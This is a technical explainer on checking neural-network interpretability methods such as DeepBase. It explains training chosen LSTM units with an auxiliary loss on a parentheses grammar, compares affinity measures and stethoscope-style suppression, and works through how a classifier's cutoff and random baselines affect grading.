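# Using auxiliary losses to specialise hidden units as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

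## Why inspection methods are hard to check

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples, but nobody specifies the steps between input and output. To find out what those steps are, researchers use inspection methods, which report which of the network's internal variables represent a given property of the input, such as whether a word is a verb. These reports are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary trained network. One remedy is to train a small network with an extra training error, called an auxiliary loss, that makes a few chosen variables follow a known rule, and then to see whether the method identifies those variables. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used this remedy to test an inspection system of the same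 name.

### A network that completes database queries

The running example in that paper is a network that completes queries in SQL, a language for retrieving records from databases. A simple query is `SELECT name FROM table`. The network reads a window of 100 characters and predicts the next one. Sellam and colleagues trained it on a thousand queries they generated at random from a toy grammar.

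It is a recurrent network, which means that it processes the text one character at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from each character to the next. In simplified form,

$$h_t = \sigma(W_1[s_t, h_{t-1}]), \qquad y_t = W_2 h_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the character at position $t$, written as a vector, $h_{t-1}$ is the list from the previous position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $y_t$ contains the scores for each possible next character. The actual network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more complex update rule, but the list $h_t$ has the same role in it. Each entry in the list is a hidden unit, and its value on a given input is its activation. In the paper's first version the network has 128 hidden units, so one 100-character window gives 128 curves of 100 points each.

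The network correctly predicted 80% of the characters in queries it had not seen, compared with one in 32 for random guessing, and about three quarters of the queries it generated were valid SQL. These figures don't show how the network makes its predictions. It might have memorised queries, learned to use only the last few characters, or learned parts of the grammar.

The most obvious way to inspect a unit is to plot its activations and look at the curve. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) found units in character-level models that track line length, quotation marks and brackets. Sellam and colleagues plotted four units of the SQL network over the start of one query. Unit 12 seems to dip at spaces, unit 86 mirrors it, and unit 97 tends to rise inside the words FROM and table. They rightly call these observations guesses based on a small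 string. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) also argues that it is hard to reach a definite or quantitative conclusion from studying single units by eye, and that the approach becomes less useful as networks grow.

### From a guess to a score

To test a hypothesis about a unit on thousands of queries, researchers have to write it as a program. This program, called a hypothesis function $h$, gives each input symbol the value that the unit would have if it tracked the stated property. For the hypothesis "this unit detects the keyword SELECT", the function returns 1 for each character of the keyword and 0 everywhere else, so the text `SELECT a` becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The unit's activations on the same text are also a list of eight numbers, and how closely the two lists agree measures how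 well the hypothesis fits the unit.

Sellam and colleagues define the inspection problem in these terms. The inputs are a dataset $D$, a set of units $U$, a hypothesis function $h$ and an affinity measure $l$, which is a statistic for how closely units follow a hypothesis. The output is

$$l(U, h, D) = \big([s_u \mid u \in U],\; s_U\big)$$

that is, one affinity score $s_u$ for each unit and one score $s_U$ for the group. The choice of $U$ matters, because some measures give a unit a different score depending on which other units are in the group.

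Some measures score one unit at a time. DeepBase's default is Pearson's correlation, which is near 1 when activation and hypothesis rise and fall together in a linear relation and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis value. It also detects nonlinear relations, such as a unit whose activation is middling inside keywords and extreme outside them. Jaccard overlap uses a threshold to convert the activation to on or off, then divides the number of positions where unit and hypothesis are both on by the number where at least one is on. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied it to image networks in *Network Dissection*, using a tool known as NetDissect. They set each unit's threshold so that it was on at only 0.5% of image locations, compared those locations with pixels that people had labelled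 "lamp", "wheel" and so on, and counted the unit as a detector if the overlap exceeded 0.04. This cutoff is low, but they report that changing it affects the number of detectors and not the ranking of networks.

A network can also spread a property over many units, none of which follows it closely. Bau and colleagues showed how much this matters by mixing the 256 units of one layer with a random rotation. The rotated layer carries exactly the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation, yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Measures for groups get round this by fitting a classifier to all the units together. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that $h_t = 1$ from a weighted sum of the activations $u_{i,t}$:

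$$P(h_t = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i u_{i,t})}}$$

DeepBase tests the fitted classifier on held-out data and uses its F1 score as the group's score. F1 combines the share of the classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The score of unit $i$ is its coefficient $\beta_i$. By default, DeepBase fits the coefficients with an L1 penalty on the sum of their absolute values, which drives many of them to exactly zero, and it reports only the units with nonzero coefficients. When two units carry the same information, the penalty may well keep one and drop the other, so a unit with a zero coefficient can still be relevant.

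The measures also differ in quality. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) put 18 of them through two tests. Both start with a hypothesis that fits a unit well. One randomly deletes half of its 1s, and the other adds random 1s until there are twice as many. Either change makes the hypothesis worse, so the score should fall. Correlation and Jaccard overlap passed both tests, while plain accuracy failed both. The difference between a unit's mean activation with and without the property, which Sellam and colleagues list among the usual single-unit measures, failed the deletion test. Most of the failures come from rare properties. If keywords made up 1% of a text, a unit that never switched on would still match the keyword hypothesis on 99% of the characters.

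### Luigi and DeepBase

DeepBase grew out of Luigi, a prototype that Sellam, Lin and colleagues described early in 2018 in a short paper, *I Like the Way You Think!* Luigi could already compare a hypothesis with either a single unit or a group of units. To try out the single-unit comparison, they repeated the work of Karpathy and colleagues, training a 128-unit network on about 6.2 million characters of Linux source code and correlating every unit with dozens of automatically generated hypothesis functions. About a dozen units stood out, including unit 53, which appeared to detect comments, and unit 127, which appeared to detect parentheses. For groups, they used a tiny network with four recurrent units that evaluates expressions such as `1|0&1`. They wrote several step-by-step procedures for the task by hand, and a classifier could identify the current step of the best-matching procedure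 from the four activations more than 99% of the time.

The first DeepBase preprint followed in August 2018. It is a database paper, mostly about speed. Users write an inspection as a short query, whose new INSPECT clause names the units, the hypotheses and the measure. One example query returns every unit in a layer whose correlation with a keyword hypothesis exceeds 0.8, at each stage of training. The system stops computing a score once the score has stabilised, and it stores the values of hypothesis functions for reuse. Sellam and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 413 times over an implementation on existing database software. They also generate hypothesis functions in bulk from a grammar, two for each grammatical category. One function is 1 at every character of the text the category covers, and the other is 1 only at the first and last characters.

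### What a high score leaves open

Speed of this kind makes the problem of multiple testing worse. In the SQL experiments, DeepBase computed correlations for up to 194,560 pairs of unit and hypothesis. Even if no unit tracked any of the hypotheses, a test at the conventional 5% significance level would flag about 9,700 of those pairs, all of them false discoveries. Sellam and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a complete treatment is beyond their paper. A high threshold helps, since pure noise hardly ever reaches a correlation of 0.8 on a long text. But activations change gradually from character to character and respond to the same words repeatedly, and two signals of that sort match by chance much more often than independent random numbers do.

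The best-known warning comes from brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with BERT, a widely used language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones, so that the network had learned nothing about film reviews. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some internal components still showed a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier on the activations also scored above chance.

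A correction for multiple comparisons should remove those correlations, but it does not help when a score is far above chance and a random network scores just as high. This happens because a random network still transforms its input, and a classifier can recover much of the input's information from the result. Sellam and colleagues saw this when they applied DeepBase to the 1,000 units of an English-to-German translation model's encoder, the part that processes the English sentence. An untrained copy of the model scored high on full stops and some other simple features, but low on almost all the grammatical ones. Only the trained model had single units with high correlations. Comparison with an untrained network is therefore a useful filter, and the grammatical features passed this test.

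The filter cannot catch a trained unit that follows something other than the hypothesis. Suppose that every query in the dataset begins with SELECT and that the keyword occurs nowhere else. A unit that switches on for the first six characters of any query, whatever they are, would then get a perfect score on the SELECT hypothesis. No affinity measure can tell "the first six characters" from "the keyword SELECT" on that dataset, because the two have the same value at every position, and more data of the same kind will not help. Sellam and colleagues warned in the Luigi paper that correlation does not guarantee that a unit has learned the hypothesis, and they proposed changing the data so that the hypothesis in question changes while the others stay fixed. DeepBase has a similar check, which swaps single input symbols and compares the changes in activation.

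Another difficulty is that a classifier trained on many units can detect a concept that the network itself doesn't compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between what a method measures and what its users claim, in which someone shows that a classifier can extract a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes it. If one unit responds to S, another to E and others to the remaining letters, a classifier can combine them into a fairly good keyword detector even though nothing in the network combines them that way. A classifier can do more of this combining when it has more units, so Luigi's result on four units is better evidence than the same percentage on a thousand would be.

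### Agreement between tools

When there is no known right answer, the natural fallback is to compare one tool with another. In the later version of the paper, Sellam and colleagues compared DeepBase's scores for parts of speech in a translation model with scores from scripts by Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues, who had studied the same question in 2017. The correlation was 0.84. They also ran DeepBase on more than 10,000 labelled images and found that its scores closely tracked those of NetDissect. They attributed the remaining differences to random or approximate steps and to differences in the software environment.

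These comparisons are good evidence that DeepBase carries out the intended analysis, but much weaker evidence that the analysis is correct. For the image comparison, Sellam and colleagues used NetDissect's own measure, Jaccard overlap, and the image collection its developers had assembled, so an error in the labels or a weakness in the measure would affect both results. Bau and colleagues note that their method works only as well as its data, because a unit that follows a concept missing from the labels scores badly. The figure of 0.84 is harder to interpret because Belinkov's scripts ran on a different model. Some parts of speech are easier to predict than others for almost any classifier on almost any model, and that alone would make two lists of scores correlate.

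There is nothing to compare some of DeepBase's output with. In one layer of the translation model, it selected 372 units for verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", and 9 for punctuation. Nobody can tell whether 372 is the right number of units for verbs, or whether DeepBase selected the right ones.

The output units of a classifier have known roles, because training assigns each one a category. Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known roles to test how reliably different measures ranked correct descriptions of a unit above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, Pearson's correlation scored 0.88, and Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the activations, scored 0.09. Training doesn't normally assign roles to hidden units, so Sellam and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to do so. The resulting accuracy benchmark is the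 first experiment in the August 2018 preprint. The later version has it in an appendix and the comparison with Belinkov's scripts in the main text.

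## Training chosen units to follow a hypothesis

The accuracy benchmark also uses an LSTM, but a much smaller one than in the SQL experiments, with only 16 hidden units. It reads strings of nested parentheses one character at a time, and its main task is still to predict the next character. Before training, the experimenter picks a hypothesis function and a few of the 16 units, called the specialised units, or $S$. Training then pushes the activations of these units towards the function's values. Sellam and colleagues specialise four units by default.

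It makes no difference which four units they pick, because the units of an untrained network have random weights from the same distribution, and swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the network's output. Any systematic difference between the chosen four and the other twelve after training therefore comes from the auxiliary loss.

### Two losses in one

After each character, the network gives a probability to every character that could come next. The task loss $g_T$ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the character that actually follows, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. The auxiliary loss $g_h$ measures the gap between the activations of the specialised units and the hypothesis function. Sellam and colleagues say only that it forces the units' output to be close to $h$. The simplest loss of this kind is the squared difference, and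 the examples below assume it. The total loss is a weighted average of the two:

$$g_M = w \times g_h + (1 - w) \times g_T$$

The specialisation weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1, and its default is 0.5.

Suppose the network has just read an opening parenthesis and the hypothesis is "this symbol is a parenthesis", so the target is 1. All four specialised units have an activation of 0.7, which gives a squared error of 0.09. The next character is a 4, and the network gave it a probability of one half, which gives a task loss of 0.69. With $w = 0.5$, the total loss at this position is $0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.69 = 0.39$. Training computes the gradient of the total loss, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many strings.

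The auxiliary loss applies only to the activations of the units in $S$. Later methods also control how the rest of the network uses those activations.

### The parentheses grammar

Sellam and colleagues took the parentheses data from an earlier paper on visualising recurrent networks. The strings consist of parentheses nested up to four deep and digits that give the current nesting level. A 2, for example, can appear only inside exactly two open pairs. The alphabet has seven symbols, the two parentheses and the digits 0 to 4.

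The two versions of the preprint give different rules for these strings. In the first version, a digit comes before every pair of parentheses, as in `0(1()1(2()))0()`. To produce that example, the rule for levels 0 to 3 has to be

$$r_i \to \varepsilon \;\mid\; i\,(\,r_{i+1}\,)\,r_i$$

Here $r_i$ stands for any text at level $i$, the vertical bar separates alternatives, and $\varepsilon$ is the empty string. Text at level $i$ is thus either nothing, or the digit $i$ followed by a pair of parentheses and then more text at the same level. In the later version, digits are optional and the rule is

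$$r_i \to i\,r_i \;\mid\; (\,r_{i+1}\,)$$

Both versions use $r_4 \to \varepsilon \mid 4\,r_4$ for the deepest level, which allows any number of 4s and no further parentheses.

The change restricts the strings considerably. Under the first rule, strings can stop at any depth, and they can close a pair and open another. The later rule has no empty alternative before level 4, so every string opens exactly four nested pairs and then closes them. The shortest string is `(((())))`. After the first closing parenthesis, every remaining character is a closing parenthesis, whereas under the first rule the network may have to recall the level to know which digit can follow. The two versions describe the experiment in almost the same words, so they probably report the same run, and it is unclear which rule generated its data.

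The later version's example is `0(1(2((44))))`. Starting from $r_0$, the rules produce it by writing the digit 0, opening a pair, writing 1, opening a pair, writing 2, opening two pairs in succession without a digit 3, and writing two 4s. Two hypothesis functions give these values for it:

| Symbol | 0 | ( | 1 | ( | 2 | ( | ( | 4 | 4 | ) | ) | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
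| Parenthesis detector | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nesting level after the symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the parenthesis detector, which depends only on the current symbol, the nesting level also depends on all the symbols before it. The levels after the string's four opening parentheses, for example, are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Counting the level after each symbol is a convention. If a closing parenthesis were counted as part of the pair it closes, the levels for the last four symbols would be 4, 3, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1, 0. A hypothesis function has to specify such details because the auxiliary loss trains the units on exact values.

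### What the specialisation weight does

The benchmark needs a value of $w$ between 0 and 1. At $w = 0$, the network trains on the task loss alone. Nothing then trains the four chosen units to follow the hypothesis, which makes this setting a useful control. At $w = 1$, the network trains on the auxiliary loss alone. The specialised units learn the hypothesis, but the weights between the hidden units and the output keep their random starting values, so the network's predictions are useless.

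A simplified calculation shows how the two losses trade off. Take a single specialised unit with activation $a$ and target $h$, and suppose that training could set $a$ freely, without having to go through weights that also affect other activations. The total loss is $w(a-h)^2 + (1-w)\,g_T(a)$. At its minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$a - h = -\frac{1-w}{2w}\; g_T'(a)$$

The unit misses its target by the task gradient $g_T'(a)$ times the factor $(1-w)/(2w)$. This factor is 4.5 at $w = 0.1$, 0.5 at $w = 0.5$ and about 0.06 at $w = 0.9$. If the task gradient at the minimum were 0.1, the unit would miss by 0.45, 0.05 and 0.006. With a target of 1, a miss of 0.45 would leave the unit about halfway between "parenthesis" and "not a parenthesis".

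The factor doesn't give the whole answer, because the task gradient itself depends on where the unit ends up. Suppose the target is 1 and the task loss would be lowest with the unit at 0. If the task loss rises steeply, as $a^2$, the total loss is lowest at $a = w$, so the default weight leaves the unit at 0.5. If it rises only a tenth as fast, as $0.1a^2$, the unit ends up at 0.53, 0.91 or 0.99 for the three weights. If the other twelve units can do the whole task, this unit's output weights can be zero. The task gradient on it is then also zero, and in this simplified setting it reaches its target at any $w$ above zero. How large $w$ has to be therefore depends on how much the hypothesis conflicts with the task.

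These numbers are an illustration, not a prediction for the DeepBase network. In a real network, the same weights set a unit's activation at every position of every string, so adjusting them to match the target at one position also affects the activation at others. Training also stops before it reaches an exact minimum.

The two losses are on different scales, so $w = 0.5$ does not give them equal influence. Guessing evenly among seven symbols gives a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 7$, or about 1.95. On the worked string, a unit that always outputs the best constant value has a mean squared error of only 0.24 against the parenthesis detector. The same $w$ would have a different effect with another auxiliary loss or with differently scaled targets. Reporting results at several weights therefore makes sense, and Sellam and colleagues varied both $w$ and the number of specialised units.

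A higher weight on the auxiliary loss makes the units more likely to follow the hypothesis, but it also makes the network less like one trained only on the task, which is the kind that inspection methods are meant for. An experimenter would want the lowest weight at which the specialised units still follow the hypothesis closely on strings outside the training data.

### Choices the recipe leaves open

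The scale of the target is one such choice. The activation of an LSTM unit lies between −1 and 1, so no unit can follow a nesting level that runs from 0 to 4. Dividing the level by four gives targets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The unit can approach 1 but never reach it, whereas dividing by five would keep the highest target below 1. Spreading the five levels over the whole range from −1 to 1 doubles the distance between neighbouring levels. This quadruples the squared error for a unit that confuses them, so the auxiliary loss has a stronger effect at the same $w$. Rescaling the target in this way does not change Pearson's correlation, so two benchmarks could look identical under an inspection method that uses correlation even though they trained the units quite differently.

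The experimenter also chooses whether to give every unit in $S$ the same target. If the targets are identical, training produces four copies of one detector, and the experimenter knows what each unit should do. Alternatively, the four units can represent the hypothesis jointly, so that someone who reads all four can work out its value. Sellam and colleagues write that the neurons' output should be close to the output of $h$, which suggests identical targets. But they also note that one unit may be enough to detect the current input, while a higher-level hypothesis may need all the units in $S$, which fits a joint representation better.

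The nesting level shows how different the two can be. If the first of four units switches on when the level is at least 1, the second when it is at least 2, and so on, their activations at level 3 are 1, 1, 1, 0, and their sum always equals the level. But on the worked string, the individual units' correlations with the level are 0.64, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.76. A search for single units with a correlation above 0.8, like the example query for DeepBase, would return only two of the four, while a classifier that uses all four would recover the level perfectly. With joint coding, the experimenter therefore knows which group of units encodes the hypothesis but not what each unit does. One unit might even encode it alone, leaving the other three free for the task.

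A larger $S$ leaves less room for the task. If four units out of sixteen all carry the same signal, the network has at most 13 different signals instead of 16. A larger $S$ can also weaken the pull on each unit. If the auxiliary loss adds up the units' squared errors, the pull on each unit is the same however many there are. If it averages them, the pull on each of four units is a quarter of what it would be on a single unit, and in the calculation above the factor at $w = 0.5$ rises from 0.5 to 2. An experiment that varies the size of $S$ at a fixed $w$ may therefore also vary the strength of the training.

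### Why the other twelve units are not blank

Any of the benchmark's sixteen units may follow the hypothesis, not just the four specialised ones. Neither loss has a term that prevents the other twelve from doing so, and in a recurrent network the auxiliary loss trains them too.

This happens because each unit's activation depends on the previous activations of all the units. Write $u_{i,t}$ for the activation of a specialised unit $i$ at position $t$, and $u_{j,t-1}$ for the activation of some other unit $j$ one position earlier. In the simplified recurrent network, the squared error of unit $i$ changes with the earlier activation of unit $j$ at the rate

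$$\frac{\partial (u_{i,t} - h_t)^2}{\partial u_{j,t-1}} = 2\,(u_{i,t} - h_t)\;\sigma'_{i,t}\;W_{ij}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $\sigma'_{i,t}$ is the slope of the nonlinear function at unit $i$. Unless one of these factors is zero, training will adjust the weights into unit $j$ so that its activation reduces the error of unit $i$ at the next character. The same reasoning applies one step further back, and so on to the start of the string, although the effect usually weakens with each step. An error on the last symbol of the worked string can in this way influence the activations at all twelve earlier symbols.

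Suppose that $S$ contains a single unit, which should switch on when the nesting level is 4. On the worked string, it has to switch on at the seventh symbol, an opening parenthesis. The three earlier opening parentheses look the same, so something in the network has to keep track of the depth. Three more units could do this, one each for "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3". At each step, the network would count how many of the four units were on at the previous step, add 1 for an opening parenthesis or subtract 1 for a closing one, and switch on that many units. The simplified network can do this calculation in a single step. Training with the auxiliary loss would then have led three units outside $S$ to help compute the hypothesis, and an inspection method that reported them as tracking the nesting level would be right.

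Recruitment is less necessary in an LSTM, where every unit has its own memory cell and could keep count by itself. But the gates that control what enters and leaves the cell also take the previous activations of all the other units as input, so the gradient still reaches those units. Whether training recruits them may well depend on the random starting weights. The parenthesis detector needs no memory, so recruitment would help it little.

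The other twelve units also receive the specialised units' previous activations at each step, so any unit with a strong connection from $S$ receives the previous value of the hypothesis. A delayed copy of the nesting level would score high because the level never changes by more than 1 between symbols, but a delayed copy of the detector would not match it well in the worked string, where the detector's value often changes from one symbol to the next.

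In an ordinary feed-forward network, where information passes from layer to layer and never returns, an auxiliary loss on some units of one layer affects the layer's remaining units only by changing the earlier layers they share. In a recurrent network, the remaining units are themselves part of the computation that leads to $S$.

An experimenter could block some of these routes by stopping the auxiliary gradient from passing into units outside $S$. The specialised units could still use whatever the other units carried, but the auxiliary loss would no longer train the others to help. Removing the connections from the other units into $S$ would go further and make $S$ a separate four-unit network. Under either measure, information could still flow out of $S$, and the other units could still learn the hypothesis because the task requires it. The benchmark therefore provides only partial ground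 truth, since the experimenter knows what some units were trained to do but not what all the others do.

### Measuring, promoting and suppressing information

Closing this gap would take a loss that pushes the hypothesis out of the other units. A related technique has such a loss. Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Stethoscopes*, attach a small side network, the stethoscope, to one layer of a main network. The side network reads the layer's activations and tries to predict some additional label, while the main network learns its own task. The main network's loss is

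$$\mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_s$$

where $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the task loss and $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the error of the side network. The side network always learns to reduce its own error. The number $\lambda$ decides how this error affects the main network:

- With $\lambda = 0$, it has no effect on the main network. The side network only measures how easily it can read the label from the layer.
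- With $\lambda > 0$, the main network also learns to reduce the error, which promotes the information in the layer.
- With $\lambda < 0$, the main network learns to increase the error while the side network keeps trying to reduce it. This suppresses the information, or at least makes it harder to read.

For positive $\lambda$ this is nearly the DeepBase loss. Dividing the DeepBase loss by $1-w$ gives $g_T + \frac{w}{1-w}\,g_h$, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $w/(1-w)$, and the default $w = 0.5$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. But DeepBase compares each specialised unit with the hypothesis directly, so training has to put the hypothesis into those units in a known form. A stethoscope reads a whole layer through its own trainable weights, so the information can sit in any combination of units, and that combination isn't known in advance. This makes promotion by stethoscope a poor source of ground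 truth about single units. However, a side network that reads only the units in $S$ would be a straightforward way to let them encode a hypothesis jointly.

Fuchs and colleagues tested stethoscopes on images of block towers. The main network predicts whether a tower will fall, which depends on whether each block supports the combined weight of everything above it. A misleading visual cue is whether each block would stay in place with nothing on top of it. An overhanging block fails this local test, yet the blocks above can hold it down and keep the tower standing. The cue gives the right answer for half of the 4,000 simulated towers and the wrong answer for the other half. With $\lambda = 0$, the stethoscopes' accuracy on the local cue peaked at a fairly late layer of the main network and then fell, while their accuracy on the tower's actual stability kept improving.

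Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019) varied $\lambda$ in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*. A network trained only on towers with a misleading cue was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Promoting information about where in the tower the instability began raised accuracy to 90%. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 16 ($w$ from about 0.33 to 0.94) improved accuracy substantially. Smaller values did little, and with much larger ones the additional label outweighed the task and accuracy fell back to chance. These limits apply to one network and one pair of losses, but they show the same trade-off as the specialisation weight. Promotion also changed how the main network did its task. When the training towers all had a helpful cue, promoting that cue made the network rely on it more, and its accuracy on towers with a misleading cue fell. An auxiliary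 loss on a few hidden units could likewise change the solution that the rest of the network learns.

### Could suppression clear the hypothesis from the other units?

Suppression worked well for the main task. Training only on towers with a helpful cue gave 66% accuracy on towers with a misleading one, and suppressing the cue raised this to 88%. One could therefore add a side network to the DeepBase recipe that reads the twelve units outside $S$ and tries to recover the hypothesis:

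$$w\,g_h + (1-w)\,g_T - \mu\,g_{\text{side}}$$

Here $g_{\text{side}}$ is the side network's error, and $\mu$ is a positive number that sets the strength of suppression. If this worked perfectly, the hypothesis would be present only in $S$, and an inspection method that reported any other unit would be wrong.

The evidence from the block towers suggests that it would not work perfectly. In an appendix, Fuchs and colleagues suppressed the local cue for 120 epochs, or passes through the training data, then froze the main network and let the side network continue to learn. The side network's accuracy recovered to the level it reached on a main network trained without suppression, so the information had been there all along. They argue that the main network had kept changing how it represented the information, so the side network could never keep up. This made the main network depend less on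 the cue, which was their aim. It is not enough for ground truth, because an inspection method examines the finished, frozen network, and the side network could recover the information once the main network was frozen.

Increasing the strength of suppression does not solve the problem. Fuchs and colleagues suppress the local cue by training the main network to make the side network give the opposite label. At a strength of about 10, the main network began to do worse on its main task, and its predictions became more closely correlated with the cue again. They explain that the main network has to extract the cue to push the side network's accuracy below 50%. If the side network is wrong 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, reversing its answers would make it right 70% of the time, so the information must be present. A better target for the DeepBase units would be a side network that performs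 at chance level.

Suppression is also easier when the information has its own channel. Fuchs and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits and hints that revealed the answer during training but were random during testing. When the hint came through a separate input with a single adjustable weight, suppression could hide it by moving that weight towards zero, and the network learned to recognise the digits. When the hint was a set of bright pixels in the image, moderate suppression still helped, but the gains soon disappeared with stronger suppression as the network began to lose information it needed to recognise the digits.

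The twelve units of the DeepBase network resemble the image with bright pixels, since they read the same characters as $S$ and contribute to the same prediction. Under the first version of the grammar, an opening parenthesis always follows a digit from 0 to 3, so the network has to distinguish digits from parentheses to predict well. This distinction is the parenthesis hypothesis. The output layer could take it from $S$, but under suppression the other units would have to work without it. Since those units also receive the activations of $S$ at every step, suppression would have to weaken those connections or cancel their effect.

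To check whether suppression worked, one could freeze the trained network and train a new side network on the twelve units alone. If the side network recovered the hypothesis as accurately as it could from a network trained without suppression, then suppression would not have removed the information from those units. If it failed, suppression would be more likely to have worked, though a larger side network might still recover the hypothesis.

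## Checking whether an inspection method finds the trained units

After training, the experimenter has a list of the units that the auxiliary loss pushed towards the hypothesis. An inspection method receives only the network, the data and the hypothesis function, so the experimenter can compare its output with the list. Sellam and colleagues inspected their networks with DeepBase's logistic regression, which predicts the hypothesis value at each symbol from the activations of all 16 units. DeepBase then returned the units whose coefficients exceeded 15.

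A coefficient of 15 is large. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and the classifier uses only this unit with a decision boundary at 0.5, the estimated probability of a parenthesis rises from about 0.06% when the unit is fully off to about 99.94% when it is fully on.

### Why the classifier may leave out trained units

The classifier has an L1 penalty, so fitting it means minimising

$$\text{mean log loss} + \alpha \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

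The log loss has the same form as the network's task loss, $\beta_i$ is again the coefficient of unit $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two specialised units follow the parenthesis hypothesis almost equally well, with activations that run from 0 to 0.95 in one and from 0 to 0.90 in the other. To shift the log-odds by 15, the classifier needs a coefficient of 15.8 on the first unit or 16.7 on the second. Under an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the coefficients, any mixture of the two is penalised more than the first unit alone. The second unit therefore gets a coefficient of zero, even though it detects parentheses almost as well. An L2 penalty, which sums the squares of the coefficients, instead spreads the weight across similar units, because two coefficients of 7.5 have squares that add up to 112.5, while the square of a single coefficient of 15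 is 225.

An inspection that returns only one of the four units in $S$ may therefore be correct. Sellam and colleagues describe the challenge of the benchmark as the possibility that the classifier may not need every unit in $S$. But this only applies if the units are redundant. If the four units encode the hypothesis jointly, each one carries something the others lack, and leaving one out is an error.

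If four units are exact copies, a coefficient of 15 on one of them gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty as a coefficient of 3.75 on each, so the fitting procedure could stop at either solution. If it stops at 3.75 on each, no unit passes the cutoff, and DeepBase would return nothing from a network with four perfect detectors. Training is unlikely to produce exact copies, but the more similar the units are, the more their individual coefficients depend on where the fitting starts and stops.

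### What the cutoff of 15 depends on

If a unit separates parentheses from digits perfectly, a larger coefficient always lowers the log loss, so without a penalty there is no best value. With the penalty, the best value depends on $\alpha$ and on how far the unit's activation moves. Take data with equal numbers of parentheses and digits, and a unit whose activation differs by $r$ between the two. The quantity to minimise is then

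$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta r/2}\right) + \alpha\beta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{r}{2\,(1 + e^{\beta r/2})}$$

With $r = 1$, the coefficient is 12.4 for $\alpha = 0.001$ and 17.0 for $\alpha = 0.0001$. A perfect detector therefore fails a cutoff of 15 under the first penalty but passes it under the second, so the cutoff means little unless the penalty strength is also given.

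The coefficient also depends on $r$. If $\alpha$ is set so that a detector whose activation runs from 0 to 1 gets a coefficient of exactly 15, one running from −1 to 1 gets only 8.2 and one running from 0 to 0.5 gets 27, because a smaller change in activation needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. An experimenter who trained the units towards targets of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 could therefore make them all disappear from DeepBase's output without making them any worse as detectors. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before fitting the classifier would remove this dependence.

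DeepBase's early stopping can also affect the coefficients. With a perfect detector, the classifier's score may stop changing while the coefficient is still growing, because the classifier already classifies every symbol correctly and further growth only increases its confidence.

The sign of the coefficient also matters, at least if DeepBase applied the cutoff literally. A unit that switches off at every parenthesis carries the same information as one that switches on, but its coefficient is negative. This doesn't affect $S$, where the auxiliary loss fixes the direction, but the cutoff could miss a unit outside $S$ that had learned the hypothesis with the opposite sign.

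The benchmark tested a rule that selected only units with coefficients above 15 in the small network. The 372 verb units in the translation model were selected by a looser rule, which included every unit with a nonzero coefficient. Even if every unit above 15 in the small network were correct, many of the 372 could have coefficients too small to pass that cutoff.

### Using the specialised units as an answer key

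One way to grade the output is to treat $S$, the set of trained units, as the answer key. Precision is the share of returned units that belong to $S$, and recall is the share of $S$ that the method returned. If $S$ has four units and a method returns three units, two of them from $S$, its precision is 67% and its recall is 50%.

These numbers need a comparison with chance, which is high in such a small network. Four units drawn at random from 16 include one member of $S$ on average, so random guessing has an expected precision and recall of 25%. The full distribution is:

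| Members of $S$ among four random units | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.05% |

At least one member appears in 73% of draws. Two correct units out of four would be weak evidence that the method works, since guessing does at least as well about a quarter of the time. Three correct units would be fairly good evidence.

The L1 penalty makes this harder because it tends to shorten the list. If DeepBase returns a single unit and that unit is in $S$, precision is perfect, but a unit picked at random would also be in $S$ one time in four. One remedy is to repeat the whole experiment with different random starting weights. If DeepBase returned a single correct unit for each of five networks, the probability of getting all five right by chance would be about one in a thousand.

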